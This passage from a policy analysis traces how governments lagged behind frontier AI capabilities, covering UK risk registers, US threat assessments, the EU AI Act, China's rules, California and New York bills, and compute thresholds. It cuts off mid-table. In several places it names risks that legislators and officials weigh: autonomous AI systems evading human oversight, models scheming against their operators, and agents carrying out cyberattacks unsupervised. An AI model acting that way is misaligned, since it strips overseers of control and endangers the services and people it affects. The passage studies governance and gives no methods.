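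Officials could test what a model was able to do, but they had to wait for evidence of what attackers were doing with it. On 22 September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates since the Five Eyes warning, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. When NCSC published its annual report on 3 November, Martin wrote that experts had still not seen a matching rise in the exploitation of flaws, although NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, was warning of one.

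On 24 November, three weeks after the annual report came out, NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). If that is accurate, the rise had been under way for five to nine weeks when the annual report was published. This may not conflict with the report, since an AI-assisted attack need not exploit a software flaw. But some delay of this kind is hard to avoid, because a victim first has to notice the attack and report it, and an investigator then has to work out that AI was involved.

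NCSC attributed the rise to easily obtained attack software, combined with cheap and capable open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. That roughly fits AISI's measurements. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Adding four to seven months to the date of Anthropic's announcement gives early August to early November 2026. The match could be a coincidence, because NCSC also said the tools gave attackers nothing a typical attacker lacked before, and they may only have made attacks cheaper.

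If a government publishes its assessment within a month of a closed model's announcement, hospitals and councils have three to six months to prepare their defences before an open model can do the same things. A yearly document with a nine-month lag usually comes out after an open model has caught up.

### Three days in cryptography

The fastest response in this area concerned mathematics rather than break-ins. A large quantum computer could break today's common encryption methods, so governments are moving to *post-quantum* methods. NIST, the American standards agency, based two of its main standards on *lattices*, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. ML-KEM is for exchanging secret keys and ML-DSA is for digital signatures. Both depend on the assumption that certain lattice problems are too hard for any computer to solve, including a quantum one.

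On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published results that unreleased Claude models had found on those problems. One is a quantum algorithm that solves some of them in *quasi-polynomial* time, so the work grows much more slowly with the size of the problem than in the best previously known methods. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the research weakens the mathematics behind the two standards only slightly, and that Anthropic sees no real-world risk to current security.

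A much better algorithm can be harmless if it is faster only on problems larger than those real systems use. In an invented example, an old method takes 2^(n/4) steps for a problem of size n, and a new one takes 2^((log₂ n)³). At n = 512, the old method takes 2^128 steps and the new one 2^729. At n = 16,384, the new method is faster, taking 2^2744 steps against 2^4096 for the old one. If real systems use sizes near 512, mathematicians would learn a lot about the problem from the new method, but it wouldn't help an attacker.

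The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) came out on the same day as the results it assessed. The group, a panel of cryptographers, found that the new attack needs vastly more computation against NIST's standards than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves far beyond practical reach. It recommended continuing the move to post-quantum methods, because much smaller quantum computers would be enough to break the systems now in use. It also advised organisations to choose the highest security level they can support and to design systems in which a method can be replaced quickly.

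NIST published its own statement on 3 December, three days after the results. It said it had assessed the research and remained confident in its post-quantum standards (NIST, 2026). It told organisations to adopt the standards faster, starting with critical systems, and called on cryptographers to revisit their projections given the rapid advances in AI. NIST had published its guidance on generative AI 500 days after GPT-4's release.

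Several things made this speed possible. Anthropic had given the results to some of the panel's members on 16 November, two weeks before publication, so the panel's same-day assessment had actually taken up to fourteen days. A computer had checked the proofs, so experts had evidence they trusted without most of the usual wait. NIST had to answer only a narrow question about standards it had written and whose weaknesses its staff had studied for years, and nobody had to agree first on what a dangerous ability is or how to measure it.

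NIST gave its verdict in one sentence, so readers who want the reasons have to go to the panel. The verdict applies to the attack as it stood on 30 November, and the Cryptography Incident Review Group thinks it reasonable to expect the attack to improve in the near future.

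## What do successive risk registers and threat assessments show?

NIST had only a narrow question to answer about the lattice results, whereas national risk registers and annual threat assessments have to cover everything from floods to foreign armies. They usually include a few paragraphs on AI. Comparing successive editions shows where officials changed their account of AI and where they kept it the same.

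### Acute and chronic risks

British officials divide the dangers facing the country into acute and chronic risks. An *acute risk* is a single event that calls for an emergency response, such as a flood or a terrorist attack. A *chronic risk* is a long-running problem, such as climate change, that gradually damages the economy, national security or people's way of life.

Only acute risks get a full entry in the National Risk Register. For each one, officials write a *reasonable worst-case scenario*, the worst version that is still plausible, and score its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. In the current pandemic scenario, up to half the population falls ill. Officials put the chance of this at 5–25% over five years and rate the impact as catastrophic. Hospitals can use numbers like these to plan staffing. The register does not include scenarios or scores for chronic risks.

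The UK government's *National Risk Register 2023*, published in August 2023, was the first edition to list AI, which it classed as a chronic risk. The 2020 edition had entries for some long-term dangers, including serious and organised crime. Officials then left chronic risks out of the next classified National Security Risk Assessment, finished in autumn 2022, and the public register followed, so the 2023 edition listed AI but did not assess it.

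The AI passages in that edition are short. Officials wrote that AI could increase harmful misinformation or, if handled improperly, make the economy less competitive. Most of the rest is about government initiatives such as the planned safety summit. The passages don't describe what a language model could do, although GPT-4 had been out for almost five months.

The AI passages were more recent than the scored entries. They refer to the March 2023 white paper and to the summit that the prime minister announced in June, whereas the scored entries rest on an assessment that officials finished before ChatGPT came out. Because the AI text had no scenario or score, officials could update it quickly, but planners could do little with it.

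The government promised a separate process for assessing chronic risks in March 2023. The first result, the Chronic Risks Analysis, came out on 8 July 2025, almost 28 months later. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025), published on 16 January 2025, had again classed AI as a chronic risk. It was the first edition under a system in which officials reassess risks continuously instead of all at once. That should have made the scores more current, but readers still waited 18 months for the next edition.

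### The 2026 register

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) came out on 14 July, 98 days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. It has 95 entries, including 8 linked scenarios. The government still classes AI as a chronic risk, according to its accompanying booklet, *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). The guide says that AI can automate cyberattacks, which makes them faster and more efficient and lowers the barrier to entry, and that the government is monitoring how AI affects the other risks. Each department responsible for an acute risk must also show how chronic risks such as AI could worsen it.

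In the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026), ministers counted seven new risks, although their press release and the guide name eight between them:

- interference in the democratic process
- cyberattacks on data infrastructure
- cyberattacks on water infrastructure
- cyberattacks on police systems
- other disruption to data infrastructure
- "digital resilience failure", a collapse of widely used computer systems
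- serious disruption to the criminal justice system
- accidental damage to the national gas network

None of these is about an AI system acting on its own. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes a water scenario in which an attacker gets into a water company's control systems and plants destructive software, and the company may need several months to recover. Officials rated all three new cyberattacks as 5–25% likely, with a moderate impact, which means up to 200 deaths and costs in the hundreds of millions of pounds.

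AI may have had little to do with these additions. The Cabinet Office mentioned the rapid spread and growing sophistication of AI as background to the new cyber risks. But according to the guide, officials added the water scenario because of reported attacks on the water sector, and digital resilience failure because of the worldwide IT outage of July 2024. The latter entry appeared two years and two editions after the outage. The new cyber risks are therefore weak evidence that officials had taken autonomous hacking ability into account. Officials seem to write scenarios more readily after real incidents than after test results.

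The register's scores for cyberattacks on infrastructure did not change either. In both 2023 and 2026, the grouped entry was rated as having a moderate impact and a likelihood of 5–25% over two years. Between those years, the best AI models went from barely managing beginner-level hacking tasks to taking over a simulated company network.

The scale itself hides a lot of change, because each likelihood band reaches five times as high as the one below it. If AI doubled the chance of an attack from 6% to 12%, the score would stay at 4. Assume that a risk is equally likely to sit anywhere within its band on a logarithmic scale. The probability that a doubling moves it into the next band is then

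ln 2 / ln 5 ≈ 0.43

so more than half of all doublings would leave the score unchanged. Officials also combine three things to estimate the likelihood of a deliberate attack: the attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of their targets. Better hacking tools mainly affect capability, and better defences may have offset part of the effect. The unchanged score doesn't prove that officials ignored AI. But a council that compared the scores in the two editions would learn nothing about what had happened to hacking in the meantime.

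There is a reasonable case for leaving AI out of the scenarios. The government plans for consequences that many emergencies share, such as power cuts and mass casualties, whatever their cause. A hospital without electricity needs its generators whether or not the attacker used AI. Leaving AI out also avoids having to rewrite 95 entries every time a company releases a model.

The argument is weaker where the cause of an emergency changes the response it needs. If an AI agent were spreading across many networks, responders would need to know how to find it and who could shut it down, and a generic plan for power cuts would not help with that. Ministers conceded something close to this 90 days after the register came out, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), dated 12 October. They announced that the National Cyber Security Centre and the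 AI Security Institute would work on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. They warned that such an incident could unfold faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments are set up to handle, and named loss of control, in which autonomous systems evade human oversight, as a risk to essential services. The announcement came 627 days after OpenAI released its Operator agent.

### Evidence from 2023 in an assessment from 2025

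The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* was supposed to be the document that covered AI properly. The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science wrote it and gave most of the 26 risks about four pages each. The AI chapter is explicitly about frontier AI. Its examples of what such systems can do include generating content, passing exams and creating images from text, which would have been a fair description in spring 2023. When the analysis was published in July 2025, o1-preview was almost ten months old and Operator more than five, but the chapter does not discuss reasoning models, AI agents or loss of control.

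The chapter has 14 footnotes, numbers 86 to 99 in the document.

| Year of the source | Footnotes | What they support |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1 | More computing makes AI more capable |
| 2023 | 7 | What AI can do; growth in computing; market power; bias (two); jobs; efficiency |
| 2024 | 2 | Fraud; the danger of an AI arms race |
| 2025 | 4 | Government strategies on AI's promise and risks (three); child abuse images |

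The 14 footnotes have a median date of 2023. The evidence on capabilities is slightly weaker than that suggests, because only three footnotes concern how able AI systems are or how fast they are improving, and none of those is later than 2023. One is the 2020 research paper on the link between computing power and performance. Another is a 2023 government review, cited for the statement that the computing used to train AI "is currently doubling every 3-4 months". That would mean growth of 8 to 16 times a year, but the figure is at least 18 months old, so it does not adequately support a claim about the current rate.

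The Chronic Risks Analysis takes its list of abilities from the Government Office for Science's Annex A, published 622 days earlier, in October 2023.

Slow production does not explain this. The 2025 sources include the National Security Strategy, which the government published two weeks before the Chronic Risks Analysis, so officials were still adding policy news at that point, as they may have done with the white paper of March 2023.

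Old evidence also can't explain why the 2025 chapter omits agents, since Annex A discusses them. The chapter takes from the annex only the abilities that were already well known. It also lists the AI Security Institute among the country's protections against AI risk but cites none of its tests, although the institute had been publishing results on agents for fourteen months.

The next chapter, on the troubles of bodies such as the United Nations and NATO, cites newer sources even though its subject moves more slowly. Its first 13 footnotes have a median year of 2024. This suggests that a broad reference work does not always rely on older sources.

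The chapter left out the trend towards systems that act without supervision, which could matter more over the next twenty years than anything it included. In the introduction, officials describe the analysis as a snapshot and don't promise to keep every part up to date. Its purpose is to help people think about that twenty-year period, so leaving out the details of particular products shouldn't matter much, but leaving out this trend is harder to defend.

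Ministers have promised a new analysis before the end of this Parliament, which can last until the summer of 2029. If they use all of that time, the gap between editions will be about four years, and an ability that doubles every six months grows 256-fold in four years.

The guide to the 2026 register tells departments to consider chronic risks "as set out in the Chronic Risks Analysis" when they update their own entries. Annex A was 993 days old on the day the register came out. Departments can use newer evidence about AI, and some probably did, but the official description they were told to start from still dated from 2023.

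### What the American threat assessments said

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American spy agencies, publishes its Annual Threat Assessment early each year. Intelligence chiefs presented the 2023 edition to the Senate on 8 March, six days before OpenAI released GPT-4, so the 2024 edition was the first that could take GPT-4 into account. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) compares the three editions since then.

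| Edition | Main points about AI | AI and disinformation |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AI is entering an "industrial age"; it might help design chemical weapons; authoritarian states may use it for surveillance and repression | Governments could generate fake content; much discussed at the hearing |
| 2025 | Russia uses AI on the battlefield, especially against drones; China wants to be the leading AI power by 2030 | Russian deepfakes, with nothing on their purpose or effects |
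| 2026 | AI is a "defining technology"; armies have used it to choose targets and speed up decisions; autonomy in war carries risks | No meaningful mention |

ODNI's *2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) gives AI a much larger role than either earlier edition. Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, presented it to the Senate Intelligence Committee on 18 March. In her written statement, ODNI (2026) expected AI to accelerate cyber threats by making both attackers and defenders faster and more effective. Gabbard also said it was critical for humans to stay in control of machines that might "autonomously violate the interests of the American people". This is an early official mention of something like loss of control, but the statement gives no evidence for it or estimate of its likelihood.

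The statement gives one dated example of AI in a cyberattack, an extortion campaign of August 2025 that hit governments, hospitals, emergency services and religious institutions. Defense One reported that Gabbard said the operation was run from China, but the written text attributes it only to "cyber actors". The example was seven months old, which is reasonable for an intelligence document. The statement does not cover what the best models could do by March 2026, such as how well they performed on the hacking tests that government laboratories were already running.

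Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview 20 days later. The first edition that can cover it is due in early 2027, almost a year after the announcement. This is nearly the longest delay a yearly schedule can cause, not counting time for writing, so most of it is due to the unlucky timing of the announcement.

The format of a threat assessment probably adds to the delay. It is organised around adversaries and mostly covers what China, Russia or a criminal group is doing with a technology, so it has no obvious place for a capability that an American company has developed but no adversary has used yet. The 2026 edition is strongest on military targeting, where other countries' armies had already shown what AI could do.

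### How disinformation disappeared

AI-made disinformation got a lot of attention in 2024. At that year's hearing, a State Department official warned that generative AI would make election interference easier, and the CIA director described AI-generated videos meant to inspire lone attackers. Avril Haines, Gabbard's predecessor, said Russia was using AI tools to influence opinion about Ukraine. In 2026 the subject came up in neither the hearing nor the report.

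AI could still produce fake text, voices and pictures at least as well as before. The day before the 2026 hearing, Kaja Kallas, the European Union's foreign policy chief, said AI had taken "cognitive warfare to the next level". Britain added interference in the democratic process to its risk register that July.

Defense One points to politics. It reports that over the previous two years, Republicans and the Trump administration had pressed social media companies to stop moderating content, made universities end monitoring programmes and closed a State Department office that dealt with misinformation. Gabbard's statement gives a more mundane but compatible reason, which is that it followed the order of priorities in President Trump's National Security Strategy. When a government decides in advance which subjects matter, its assessments may leave out a subject even if analysts have plenty of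 evidence on it.

The same caution applies to AI's larger role in 2026. The White House and the Pentagon had become much more interested in AI over the preceding year, and the writers may have responded to that as much as to progress in the models. Counting how often a threat assessment mentions AI therefore measures political attention as well as technical understanding, and outsiders can't easily separate the two.

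### Does public silence mean ignorance?

Civil servants could fairly object that this evidence covers only what they choose to publish, and that they have good reasons to withhold some things, such as to avoid showing attackers where the country is weak.

Early in 2026 a member of the British Parliament asked whether the next National Risk Register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) replied on 25 February in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology keeps its own AI risk register. He said it covers the full range of AI risks to security, defence, the economy and society, and includes loss-of-control scenarios.

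Someone in government had therefore considered loss of control by February 2026 at the latest. But the question was about the public register, and Jarvis neither promised nor refused to add the scenarios, writing that the government keeps the register's risks under review. When the new edition came out 139 days later, the government's announced additions did not include loss of control.

The objection is weaker for the 2023 edition. The government said that the public register followed the structure and content of the classified assessment, and that it had dropped chronic risks because the classified version had. The classified assessment, the main secret document on national risks, was finished in autumn 2022 and had no fuller assessment of AI as a chronic risk than the public version, though officials elsewhere may have been writing secret papers about AI.

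### What American officials say about their own side

A survey also provides evidence beyond the published documents. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of specialists in American national security, conducted between 30 April and 15 July. Of the 350 people invited, 111 completed it. Of these, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, and their median length of service was ten years.

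The respondents knew a good deal about AI. Their median forecast for AI of roughly human-level general ability was 2032. In the optional section on cybersecurity, 92% judged that current AI agents could find software flaws by themselves faster than experts, and 82% that agents matched human experts on specific tasks. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will be operating outside human control within ten years was 33%, although they disagreed widely, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. (In its online summary, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) garbles this result and reports that 33% of respondents expected such a loss of control.)

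In the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, nearly all respondents agreed that the national security community they worked in underestimates the pace of AI and adapts slowly. One wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." When asked about the biggest gaps in the country's defences against AI threats, 59% chose the speed of response and 48% chose laws and regulations.

These results should be heavily discounted. The researchers recruited people through their professional networks and participants' suggestions, so the sample does not represent American officials in general. Of the respondents, 55% had expertise in technology or technology policy, and 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy in some form. Such people are likely to think their colleagues are behind. The survey was also supported by the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligent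 AI until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

The near-universal agreement comes from an optional question about the most significant gap in the community's understanding of AI. Anyone who saw no important gap had little reason to answer. The researchers used a language model to help find common themes in the written answers, although people then checked the results against the full text.

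The survey's timing also makes it hard to use for measuring a lag. All the answers came after the announcement of Mythos Preview, when hacking by AI was in the news, so they show what these people believed in the summer of 2026, not in March, when the threat assessment came out. The survey is still decent evidence that informed people inside a government can hold up-to-date views that its main public documents don't contain, though it is weak evidence about how many such people there are.

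### Who can use an unpublished assessment?

Knowledge that stays inside a department still benefits some people. Ministers can read it before making decisions, officials can use it to choose which models to test, and a government can react faster to an incident it has already thought about.

Government departments and local resilience forums write their response plans from the classified National Security Risk Assessment, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering. The forums, of which England has 38, bring together the emergency services and other local bodies. They can therefore learn about the risks in that assessment even though it is classified. But Jarvis placed loss of control in a different register, which belongs to the science department, and did not say whether local forums receive it. A forum whose members have only the national assessment may have no loss-of-control scenario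 to practise.

Businesses and charities outside these arrangements depend on the public documents. A small water company can copy the scenario of an attack on its control systems from the 2026 register into its own plans, but it would have to invent a scenario for AI agents that escape control.

Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP whose question Jarvis answered, learned that the government had loss-of-control scenarios but not what happens in them, how likely officials think they are or which department would take charge. Without this information, an MP cannot judge whether a bill goes far enough or whether the emergency services have enough money. The public knows even less. When the register has no entry for a danger, people can't tell whether officials think it is remote, have not considered it or have decided not to publish it.

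Recording a risk privately also doesn't guarantee that anyone prepares for it. The science department's register included loss of control by 25 February 2026. On 12 October, 229 days later, ministers announced what they called new work on responding to incidents involving AI agents. Earlier preparations may also have been secret, but if so, the government had not publicly told the hospitals and utilities that would have to carry them out.

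## How long did new capabilities take to reach bills and laws?

Emergency plans bind the public bodies that follow them, but usually only a law can make an AI company test a model or report an accident. Four dates matter for each law: when a draft first covered the capability, when legislators adopted the text, when the duties began to apply, and when an authority could enforce them. For the EU's AI Act, the first of these dates came three months before GPT-4's release and the last came more than three years after it.

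### The EU AI Act from 2021 to 2026

OpenAI's GPT-3 was almost eleven months old when the European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by what people use them for. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. A model like GPT-3 has no single use, so it didn't fit any of the proposal's categories.

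National governments were discussing general-purpose AI before ChatGPT existed. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council (the body in which governments negotiate EU laws), added a clause exempting it. France proposed duties for it the following May, and ministers agreed a version of them on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT came out. They wanted to apply the high-risk rules to general-purpose systems that might be used in high-risk products, and left the details to the Commission. Their examples of what these systems do included translation, speech recognition and answering questions, so they apparently had in mind components for other software rather than a model that could be dangerous by itself.

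The European Parliament went further on 14 June 2023, three months after GPT-4's release. It added a separate article on foundation models, its term for large models that others can build on. Developers would have to identify and reduce risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy. Reuel and Undheim point out that legislators could add such rules only because they were still negotiating the Act. If these models had become popular after it became law, it might have been largely ineffective at regulating them.

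The duties nearly disappeared in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy argued for voluntary codes instead. The compromise that December kept binding rules at two levels. Every developer of a general-purpose model has to document it and have a copyright policy. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training took more than a set amount of computation. None of the three institutions' earlier texts had contained this threshold.

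| Step | Date | After GPT-3 | After GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal, without general-purpose models | 21 April 2021 | 11 months | 23 months before |
| Council's text, with the first agreed duties | 6 December 2022 | 30 months | 3 months before |
| Parliament's text on foundation models | 14 June 2023 | 37 months | 3 months |
| Final adoption | 21 May 2024 | 48 months | 14 months |
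| Entry into force | 1 August 2024 | 50 months | 17 months |
| Duties for general-purpose models apply | 2 August 2025 | 62 months | 29 months |
| Commission can enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | 74 months | 41 months |

Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the European Commission can now inspect models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover. These powers came six years after GPT-3, and drafting took less than half of that time.

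The EU then amended the Act much faster than it had written it. The Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, and they were in force eight months later, by 27 July 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) shows that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published one relevant standard in October 2026.

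As a result, the high-risk rules, the oldest part of the law, will take effect last, more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them. The rules for general-purpose models went from the ministers' first agreed text to enforcement in 44 months. They probably moved faster because they did not depend on formal standards. Developers can instead follow a code of practice that independent experts drafted in under a year.

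In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act regulates too much, calls the amendments more cosmetic than real and concludes that Brussels only bought time. People who think the Act regulates too little could also complain, because none of the 47 recitals, the numbered paragraphs that give the reasons for the amendments, mentions AI agents or the computation figure. Yet Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and announced Claude Mythos Preview while the amendments were being negotiated.

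The amendments did address one other capability by banning AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The recitals cite the widespread use of such systems since the Act's adoption. The ban applies from 2 December 2026. Legislators could evidently respond to a new capability within months when it had already harmed many people.

### What China gained and lost by being quick

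China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft measures on generative AI on 11 April 2023, 28 days after GPT-4's release. It issued the final version on 13 July, and the measures took effect on 15 August, 154 days after GPT-4's release. The EU's institutions hadn't agreed on a text by then.

The regulator was reacting to chatbots and image generators. It defined generative AI by the ability to produce text, images, audio or video, and most of the duties concern what the public might see. It could act quickly because it was issuing an administrative regulation, which needs no legislative vote. It could also reuse the system of registration and security reviews from its earlier rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

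The first draft came quickly, but parts of it were unworkable. It would have required companies to guarantee that their training data was true, and to retrain a model within three months to stop it from repeating a forbidden output. No developer of a large language model could promise either. After a month of public comments, the regulator required only effective measures to improve the data, dropped the three-month deadline, and exempted research and other systems not offered to the public. This suggests that consultation is worth a delay of a few months.

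The early rules gave Chinese companies some certainty. About two weeks after the measures took effect, the authorities let the first group release their chatbots to the general public. But the measures barely address the other abilities that worried Western governments about GPT-4. They contain no tests for help with hacking or biological weapons, and they don't mention agents. If an AI system broke into a company's network, that would violate other Chinese laws, but these measures would do little to make its developer check for that ability beforehand. China therefore had the shortest lag partly because its regulator took on a smaller problem.

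### Bills in California, New York and Congress

The next table gives all four dates in months after GPT-4's release. Where nothing has happened yet, the figure is a minimum.

| Text | First draft covering frontier models | Adoption | Duties apply | Enforceable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, interim measures | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| EU, rules for general-purpose models | 3 before | 14 | 29 | 41 |
| California, SB 1047 | 11 | Vetoed | – | – |
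| California, SB 53 | 28 | 31 | 34 | 34 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 24 | 33 | 46 (planned) | 46 (planned) |
| US Senate, Romney and others | 21 | Lapsed | – | – |
| US Senate, Hawley and Blumenthal | 31 | Not adopted | – | – |
| UK, promised bill | More than 33 | More than 41 | – | – |

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, which meant the successors of GPT-4. Their developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. The bill's "critical harms" included weapons of mass destruction, attacks on infrastructure, and grave damage by a model acting with limited human oversight. The last of these describes an agent without using the word, even though agents rarely finished anything useful at the time.

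Reasoning models do not appear in SB 1047, because legislators passed it two weeks before OpenAI released o1-preview. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, 17 days after that release. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

At the time of the veto, Newsom also asked three scholars to lead a study of how the state should govern such models. The resulting *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) was published on 17 June 2025, 278 days after o1-preview and 145 days after Operator, OpenAI's browsing agent. In a section on what had changed since the veto, Bommasani and colleagues attribute much of the recent progress to using more computation while a model is running. They describe Operator booking tables and ordering groceries with little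 supervision, but say the evidence that agents are practical is uneven and immature.

The group took most of its account of AI from the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, whose evidence ended in December 2024. This could have left California with an outdated picture, but the extra section added company safety documents from as late as May 2025, such as Anthropic's explanation of why it had put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4. Other bodies that rely on someone else's yearly review could add a similar section with little effort.

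Wiener tried again with SB 53. The bill dealt mainly with whistleblowers and public computing facilities until 9 July 2025, when he added rules for frontier developers and presented them as based on the group's advice. Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026. Developers must publish safety information and report critical incidents, and the largest must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. These risks include a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model that evades its developer's control. This wording again covers agents without naming them. The law addresses reasoning models indirectly, by counting the computation spent on reinforcement learning, the method used to train them, towards its threshold of 10^26 operations.

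Wiener did not follow all of the advice. The experts had recommended against using training computation alone to decide which companies a law covers. They were also wary of using company size, because small companies such as DeepSeek can build influential models. SB 53 uses both, applying its strictest duties only to companies that exceed the computation threshold and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

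Legislators introduced New York's RAISE Act in March 2025 and passed it in June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version passed in June also covered some cheaper models made by distillation from stronger ones, a method DeepSeek had drawn attention to two months before the bill was introduced. Reportable incidents included a model acting on its own in ways no user had asked for.

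Congress has produced bills but no law on frontier risk. Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced one on 19 December 2024, the day before OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3. Their main concern was AI help with weapons and cyberattacks, and the bill lapsed two weeks later when that Congress ended. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing by the Department of Energy before models are released. They wanted testers to look for loss of control and for models that scheme against their operators, both dangers of capable agents. Both bills again used 10^26 operations as the threshold.

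### The bill that Britain promised

Britain's new Labour government announced in the King's Speech of July 2024 that it would seek to regulate the developers of the most powerful AI models, a group its election manifesto had described as a handful of companies. Ministers postponed the planned bill several times and had published no draft by the end of 2025. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) still described British frontier regulation as emerging and non-statutory.

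There is no draft to read, so nobody can say whether ministers would cover agents or reasoning models. By then, at least 41 months had passed since GPT-4, as long as the EU took to reach enforcement. Britain had one of the first government laboratories to test agents, so a lack of information about what AI could do cannot explain its slowness in making law.

### Why lawmakers count computation

Most of the Western texts use a training-compute threshold, a legal trigger set by the amount of computation used to train a model. The unit is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. A common estimate for language models is

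C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. That comes to about 3 × 10^23 operations. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) lists an estimate of 2.2 × 10^25 for GPT-4, about 70 times as many.

The EU's figure of 10^25 is about 32 times GPT-3's total and less than half of GPT-4's, so it separates the model that governments had largely ignored from the one that alarmed them. The American figure of 10^26, which first appeared in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, is 4.5 times the estimate for GPT-4. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) places 10^25 at the frontier, where models may already be dangerous, and 10^26 above it, where new abilities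 are hard to predict. The EU therefore covered the best existing models, while the American order targeted the next generation.

*Data-Centric AI Governance* calls the American figure arbitrary. No known danger begins at exactly 10^26 operations, but most legal limits are similarly inexact, and in 2023 the models trained with the most computation were generally the most capable. Bommasani and colleagues also note that a company can estimate the computation before training starts, so it knows early which duties it will have, whereas test results are available only once the model exists and the number of users only after release.

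A fixed computation threshold becomes outdated even if AI development continues on its current path. The same group estimates that the computation used to train leading models grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, if leading models are at the threshold when it is set, their successors use 64 times as much computation three years later, and the law covers many models that are no longer exceptional. Better training methods also let developers build equally capable models with less computation, so some of these models fall below the threshold.

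### What reasoning models did to the threshold

Reasoning models made the second problem much worse, because they get part of their ability from computation at the time of use. DeepSeek-R1 is a good example. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model it is based on uses 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European figure and a thirtieth of the American one. The extra training in reasoning added comparatively little. R1 shook stock markets but would have triggered neither threshold. (The American one no longer applied, since President Trump revoked the order on the day R1 came out.)

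*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives a more extreme example. A model trained with 10^24 operations might perform like one trained with 10^27 if each answer used 10,000 times as much computation. OpenAI had demonstrated o3 with 10,000 times as much computation as its smallest reasoning model, so the factor is not fanciful. If the same exchange rate held at every scale, then

effective training = actual training × k^(3/4)

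where k is how many times more computation goes into each answer. With k = 22, the model trained with 10^24 operations would perform like one at the EU's threshold. With k = 464, it would match the American one. An answer that used to cost one cent would cost 22 cents in the first case and $4.64 in the second.

These are illustrations rather than measurements, and the exchange rate surely differs between tasks. Ansari uses a milder one, in which 10^24 training operations might achieve what would otherwise take 10^26. The cost per answer also limits the problem, because a company serving millions of people would probably prefer to train a bigger model, which the law would cover. But a criminal who needs only one good attack may be willing to pay $4.64 for it.

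None of the regimes that Ansari compares sets duties based on computation at the time of use. The EU and California count the additional training that produces a reasoning model, but not how long the model then works on each question, which the developer or even a customer can change after release.

One proposed fix, from *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, is a second, lower threshold of perhaps 10^24 for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. That threshold would have covered R1. This category of models would have been narrow in early 2025, but by that October every major developer was training its models this way, so the lower threshold would now apply to a large part of the industry.

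Another option is to define frontier AI by its capabilities instead of a fixed amount of computation. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written mainly by researchers at Chinese institutions, does this and includes agents in its definition. This works well in a report, but if a law used such a definition, companies would need to know which tests count and who decides.

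### Can anyone change the number?

| Text | Trigger | Who can change it | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The Commission | Still 10^25 in September 2026 |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | The Commerce Department | Revoked in January 2025, unchanged |
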